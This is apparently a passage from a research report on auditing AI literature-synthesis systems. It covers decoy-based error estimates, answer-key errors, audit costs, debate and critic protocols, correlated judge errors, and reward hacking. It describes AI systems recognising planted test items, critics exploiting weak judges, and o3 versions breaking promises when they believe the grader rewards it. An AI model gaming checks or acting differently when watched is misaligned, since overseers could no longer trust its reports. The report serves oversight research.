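
An overseer can use samples and overlap estimates to count errors in what a system wrote. The overseer can also test how readily the system produces convincing connections from a literature that contains no real ones.

Researchers in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, routinely use a similar method. They measure fragments of peptides, which are short pieces of protein, with a mass spectrometer, then use software to match thousands of measurements to a database of known sequences. Because nobody can check every match by hand, they add decoys to the database, which are shuffled or reversed versions of the real sequences and should not be in the sample. A wrong match should land on a decoy about as often as on a real sequence. If 1,000 matches to real sequences and 20 matches to decoys pass a given score, about 20 of the 1,000 are probably wrong. *Target-decoy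 search strategy for increased confidence in large-scale protein identifications* argues that the assumptions behind this method are reasonable.

A related method, entrapment, tests whether the software's own error estimates are right. The tester adds false sequences without revealing to the software which ones they are. Suppose there are as many false sequences as real ones, and the software reports 980 real and 20 false. At least 2 per cent of the reported sequences are wrong. But about 20 more wrong matches have probably landed on real sequences, where nobody can see them, so 4 per cent is a better estimate. If there are r false sequences for every real one, the formula is

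F(1 + 1/r) / (R + F),

where F and R are the numbers of false and real sequences reported.

Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, reviewed 17 published entrapment studies and found only three that used the results correctly. A common mistake was to present the lower figure, 2 per cent in this example, as evidence that the error rate was low.

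No published study appears to apply the full target-decoy method to the text of scientific articles. The closest work shuffles networks of extracted relations. *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights into how biomedical entities are related* describes 200 shuffled copies of a network of drugs, genes, diseases and other concepts. The shuffling replaces links A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B, so every concept keeps its number of links but the links become meaningless. The researchers then compared the score of each real connection with its scores in the shuffled copies.

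*The probability of edge existence due to node degree* used the same kind of shuffling to examine why programs that predict missing links succeed. Often, most of their performance came from the number of links each concept had.

For a literature-based discovery system, the overseer would run the same search and checks on the real network and on a shuffled one. If 200 connections pass with the real network and 50 with the shuffled one, perhaps a quarter of the 200 are false. That estimate is probably too low, because a shuffled network contains mostly nonsense, and a false connection built from sensible links, such as treating anaemia with beta blockers, will pass more easily than a random one.

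Language models need better decoys than "fish oil lowers tonsillitis", which they will detect as nonsense. They may also answer from their training data and ignore the altered papers. The decoys would have to be realistic papers with, for example, the direction of an effect reversed or one blood protein replaced by another. They would also have to agree with each other. When Zhu and colleagues tested research agents with false documents, they fixed each false conclusion and its figures in advance and then had a model repeat them in every document. An invented link can also happen to be true, in which case the test counts a right answer as a mistake.

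*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes an artificial literature of materials data in which every error is known. With 15 per cent of the records wrong, comparing different papers on the same material caught 58 per cent of the errors, and adding other checks raised this to 81 per cent. But comparing papers could not catch errors about materials with only one or two reports, and just over half of the materials had only one. Cross-literature claims often rest on neglected findings with just as little support.

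### Errors in the reference answers

The people who supply the correct answers for planted cases can also make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems with answers worked out by experts. The researchers first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong, but the experts rechecked and found subtle errors in their own solutions. The model was right in all of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50. A later check found that two of the questions had not fully specified their conventions, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

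As systems improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of the disagreements between system and key. If a system is wrong on 2 per cent of items and the key is wrong on a different 5 per cent, about 70 per cent of the disagreements come from errors in the key. An overseer who counts every disagreement as a system error will estimate an error rate of 7 per cent instead of 2.

Rechecking only the disagreements can bias the result in the system's favour, since it can raise the score but never lower it. This was probably a minor problem in the physics test, because two solvers are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance. But Chandra and colleagues say that some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a model and the answer key could share a mistake. An overseer should also recheck some of the agreements. The expert should be asked to judge the two answers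 without labels, so that a confident explanation from the model carries no extra weight.

Similarly, an AI model asked to plant an error may produce an acceptable variation instead, and a reviewer who doesn't flag it then appears to have missed an error. Litvak spot-checked the 100 planted errors but did not verify all of them by hand.

### Systems that recognise the test

All these estimates assume that a system treats test items like any others. *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* (Yi and Fu, 2026) describes how this assumption fails in proteomics. Some software narrows its database before the main search and may discard more of the false test sequences than of the real ones. Too few test sequences then appear in the results, so the error rate looks lower than it is.

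An AI system that recognises decoys would have the same effect. If the system recognised 80 per cent of the 50 decoy connections in the example as fakes and rejected them, only ten would pass. The estimated share of false connections would fall from 25 to 5 per cent, although the system would be no better at judging real ones. No published study seems to have measured how often AI systems recognise planted items in audits of this kind.

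Publishing a test makes later models more likely to recognize it, because they may train on it. Litvak accepts that releasing the 100 errors ends their usefulness, and suggests planting new ones in other papers. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers that appeared after the models' training cutoffs. Before an audit, an overseer can give a model a mix of planted and real statements and ask which are planted. If the model does better than chance, the planted statements need revising.

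A random sample of finished statements avoids this problem because the system cannot predict which ones overseers will check. Another reason to check some background statements is that a system could learn to be careful only with the claims that overseers usually examine.

### What an audit costs

Figures for how many expert hours such audits take are hard to find. The Kosmos team assumed that reading a paper takes 15 minutes. If checking a statement takes as long, 300 checks take 75 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work. Bounding the error rate at 0.1 per cent requires 3,000 checks with no errors, which would take more than four months. Finding out that a system is bad takes much less time. If a fifth of its statements are wrong, an auditor will need five checks on average to find the first error.

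Reference answers can take even more work. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem in their test takes a world expert about a day or less, so all 50 could take up to about 50 days of expert work. Astra solved them for under $3 each.

A second reader catches more but adds a good deal of work. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a trial in which one person screening abstracts missed 13 per cent of the relevant studies and two people missed 3 per cent. Using one person takes about 60 per cent less time. At 15 minutes per statement, a second reader would need about five hours for the 20 essential statements in the earlier example and 250 hours for all 1,000.

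Overseers can also save time by looking for faults that are quick to confirm. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way*, a simulation study, notes that auditors will struggle to identify false findings directly, because studies that overturn them often go unpublished. Auditors can instead compare a trial's published outcomes with those in its protocol. One project did this for 67 trials in leading medical journals and found differences in 58. A difference does not prove the result is false, but overseers can use it to decide which cited trials to examine first.

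## Using AI critics and debate to extend human review

Checking 300 statements takes about two weeks, so an overseer might want AI to help check them too. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In its experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than the assistant or the people alone.

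The simplest kind of help is an AI critic, a model that looks for faults in another model's output and reports them to a human judge. The skeptic agent in the smoothing study was such a critic. Critics can invent faults, so an overseer should test them on planted cases before relying on them.

### Summaries of summaries

Decomposition splits a task too big for a person to judge into pieces small enough to judge. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used it to train GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarises short sections of a book, then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues until only one is left. People rate each summary against the text it was made from, either a passage of the book or a set of earlier summaries. They don't have to read the whole book, which would have cost over 50 times as much per rating.

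To test the results, Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of 40 popular new books. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but their average score was well below that of human summaries. Summaries of whole books also scored much lower than the individual steps, because errors accumulated from one step to the next.

Some errors came from a lack of context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model was given only that passage and described a request for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also warn about details that seem minor in every chapter but matter a great deal in the book as a whole, such as clues in a mystery.

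A cross-literature claim depends on details of this kind. A good summary of fish oil papers could concentrate on heart disease and leave out blood viscosity. A good summary of Raynaud's papers could leave it out too, since only a few of them mention it. Nobody working from these two summaries could make Swanson's connection. If each level of summary keeps a minor detail 30 per cent of the time, and three levels separate the papers from the first summary that covers both subjects, both details would survive about once in 1,400 attempts.

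Decomposition is safer for checking a claim than for finding one, because a reader who already knows the claim knows which details to keep. The overseer can check the two links of the fish oil claim separately against the papers. A fact that undermines the claim could still be missed if it concerns neither link.

### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way. The debaters take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each can gain by exposing the other's mistakes. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

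The judge can read little because the debaters narrow the dispute. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a critic claims that one function in a large change to a computer program returns a wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step. They end up disagreeing about which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the program. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge can in theory inspect only a very small part of a debate, even for complex problems.

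Early experiments used reading comprehension, in which the debaters had read a long text and the judge had not. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, and the arguments did not help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a round of counter-arguments, which made no difference either.

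Longer debates worked better. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited debaters, including members of a university debate team. Each debater could show the judge short quotations from a science-fiction story, which software confirmed were genuine. The two sides together could reveal at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story per round. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters, also with verified quotations. Both groups compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

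| Experiment | Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. But when Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, debate did no better than a single adviser. In their debates between humans, 46 per cent of the judges' errors came in debates where the honest side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

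*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, and debate again beat a single adviser. But when the judge could see all the material, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone. Much of the benefit in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from getting hidden evidence to the judge, which is encouraging for an overseer who has not read the papers. However, those experiments used stories that each contained a definite answer and that both debaters could read in full. Scientific papers contradict each other, and no debater will have read them all.

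### Newer tests with weaker judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on little-known scientific and technological topics with 507 people in total. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser did not help.

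The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6 per cent is low for a choice between two answers, where guessing would average 50 per cent. The percentages are consistent with 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 judges. If that is the sample, the final accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 67 per cent, so the judges may have done no better than guessing. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

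Style can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case to influence the judge. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only the versions that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect in ordinary debates is probably smaller.

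The assumption that truth is easier to defend may also depend on what the judge already knows. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of the answer, language models were about equally persuasive for true and false claims. The conversations involved only one model, with no opponent to object, but an overseer reviewing a claim from an unfamiliar field will usually be unsure too.

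In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on coding and logic problems. Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

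Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest a low-effort procedure in which the overseer asks for one independent critique of each important claim and checks the objections against the sources. The models could also work together to narrow their disagreement to a specific point the judge can check. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

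### The fish oil claim in a debate

Suppose a synthesis recommends testing fish oil in Raynaud's patients because it makes blood less viscous. Alice defends the recommendation in a debate, and Bob attacks it. A program confirms that every quotation matches its paper word for word.

Bob first objects that the cited trial measured clotting, not viscosity. Alice quotes a line from the results reporting that viscosity fell, and Bob loses the point. He then quotes the methods section, which says all the volunteers had very high blood fats. This confirms who took part, but leaves open whether fish oil would thin the blood of a typical Raynaud's patient. Alice has to find another trial or narrow her claim.

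The remaining disputes get harder to settle by quotation.

| Dispute | What quotations can show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Do Raynaud's patients have viscous blood? | One study found that they do, and another found that they do not | Which study is right |
| Does viscous blood cause the attacks? | Another treatment that thins the blood also reduced attacks | Whether it worked by thinning the blood |
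| Is the idea new? | An earlier paper already proposed it, if Bob can find one | Whether such a paper exists, if he cannot |
| Does fish oil help these patients? | Nothing, until somebody runs a trial | The whole question |

The judge has read perhaps a page of quotations instead of the 59 articles in Swanson's two groups. That may be enough to approve a small trial, but not to recommend fish oil to patients. The result also depends on how well Bob searched. If both debaters used the same search tool and it missed a contrary paper, the judge won't hear about it.

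### Errors that neither side can find

Bob could attack the claim about the volunteers because he knew where the weakness was. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that an honest debater often can't find the weakness. A dishonest debater could make a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no solution and thought it might seriously limit both debate and methods based on decomposition.

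Suppose Alice is debating Bob and supports a false conclusion with 40 steps, each based on a different paper. Neither debater knows which step is wrong, and Bob gives each a 97.5 per cent chance of being right. If errors are independent, he can fairly point out that the chance of all 40 being right is only 36 per cent. But if the rules make him choose one step to attack, he will probably choose a sound one, and Alice will defend it successfully. A judge who sides with Alice in such cases will accept false conclusions, but distrusting every long argument would mean rejecting true ones as well.

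Irving and colleagues' original theory avoids the problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the error. A later protocol, doubly-efficient debate, drops that assumption but requires a debater to write out the whole argument in steps a human can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. For a synthesis of 1,500 papers, the argument would have to include every judgement about every paper that affected the conclusion.

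Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, shifts the burden of finding an error from Bob to Alice.

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, until the question is simple enough for a human to judge.

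Bob no longer needs to know which of the 40 steps is wrong. He can give each a realistic probability, and Alice loses if she can't show that any of those probabilities is mistaken. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does. They also prove that an honest Alice can win if she can find a stable way to split up her claim.

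An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims do not greatly change the verdict on the main one. Long chains can easily be unstable. If Bob raised his estimate for each of the 40 steps from 97.5 to 99.5 per cent, the chance that all are right would rise from 36 to 82 per cent. An argument this unstable can lose even if it is correct. One with several independent routes to the same conclusion has a better chance. For an overseer, wrongly rejecting some good claims is usually safer than accepting bad ones.

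These proofs also assume that humans judge the final, simple questions correctly, and they apply to players who follow good strategies, which real models may not learn. The theory is still changing. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability differently.

### When models make the same mistakes

Instead of arranging a debate, an overseer could ask several models about a claim and trust it if they all accept it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9 per cent of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99 per cent of the time when they all agreed.

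The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula used earlier for ten related papers, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The full panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8. Some of these items are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be interpretations that most people reject rather than outright mistakes. But in *SLMJury* (2026), which tested smaller models as judges, the best panel of three also beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

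Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measure how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the earlier example of two independent checks, each with a 5 per cent false-pass rate, 34 per cent of the candidates that passed both were right. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' answers. If the two checks were correlated to the same degree, they would both pass 1.4 per cent of the wrong candidates instead of 0.25 per cent, and only about 8 per cent of the candidates that passed both would be right.

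Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed the share of false claims that both accepted. That share fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent under one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent under another. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than differences in family. Better models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

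An overseer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "fish oil lowers blood viscosity" and "fish oil does not lower blood viscosity". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both models accept only the false statement, they will appear to agree on the truth. The overseer therefore also needs another kind of check, such as having a person consult the paper or testing the claim on new data.

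### Models that rank hypotheses

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, August 2026) tested whether models could pick a paper's actual hypothesis from a list of 16, given the paper's background and research question. The test used 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines. When asked for its top five, GPT-5 ranked the actual hypothesis first for 16.6 per cent of papers and included it in the top five for 41.7 per cent. Guessing would achieve 6.25 per cent and 31 per cent respectively.

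Rajwal and colleagues also report that the actual hypothesis beat an alternative in only 37.4 per cent of GPT-5's head-to-head comparisons. This is below chance because they counted the actual hypothesis as losing to all 15 alternatives whenever it was outside the top five. If it were instead treated as tied with the alternatives that were also outside the top five, and those ties were split evenly, the figure would be about 57 per cent, slightly better than chance.

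The researchers got better results by using an open model's word probabilities to measure how predictable each hypothesis was than by asking for an opinion. The most predictable hypothesis was the actual one for about 33 per cent of papers. The best of 14 combinations of model and scoring formula reached 53.1 per cent, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

Surprisingly, that combination used the smallest model, with one billion parameters. Its scores may have reflected writing quality more than scientific merit, since experts wrote the actual hypotheses and the alternatives may read less well. The test also measured only whether a hypothesis was the one in the published paper, not whether it was true. A score based on predictability is especially risky for cross-literature claims, which combine subjects that rarely appear together, because it could easily rank a neglected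 connection below a familiar but trivial one.

### When the check becomes the reward

A developer with a good automatic checker may want to train the system to score well on it. The system can then learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, showed this with a model that solved mathematics problems and got its rewards from a weaker model acting as judge. As training continued, the judge's rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell.

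The researchers then trained the same model to act also as a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent when the rewards came from the known correct answers. But the critic could also exploit the judge when it had no word limit, writing longer and longer critiques and winning almost every time.

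In a cruder example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a judge model at one stage of training accepted 97 per cent of unfinished wrong answers. A citation checker could fail in similar ways, such as by approving vague sentences that almost any paper would support.

Training may also change how a system behaves when it expects a check. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a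 promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. The task was artificial, and OpenAI did not release these versions, but a system trained against citation checks might behave the same way. It might report contrary evidence only where it expected to be checked for it, and its score on the check would not reveal this.

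Rewards based on what later happens are harder to game, because a persuasive argument can't change the result of an experiment. One option is to give a system only papers published before some date and reward it when later papers confirm its claims. But as with time-slicing, the system would learn to predict popular subjects and obvious next steps, and would get no reward for a true connection that nobody had studied. If a language model decides whether a later paper matches a claim, the system could also learn to write claims vague enough to match almost anything.

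Rewarding success in new experiments avoids most of these problems, but it is slow and expensive. It can also reward about three wrong hypotheses for every right one, if experiments have the error rates in the earlier example and only 1.9 per cent of the hypotheses are right, as with the ideas DeepScientist chose to test. Repeating each successful experiment before giving the reward would remove most of the wrong ones, provided the repeat did not share the first experiment's faults. The system could also learn to propose hypotheses that pass the easiest assays.

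Whatever reward the developer uses, the overseer should keep at least one check out of training, such as an expert's review of a random sample of statements. If the automatic checker's score keeps rising while the expert finds as many errors as before, the system is probably learning to satisfy the checker.
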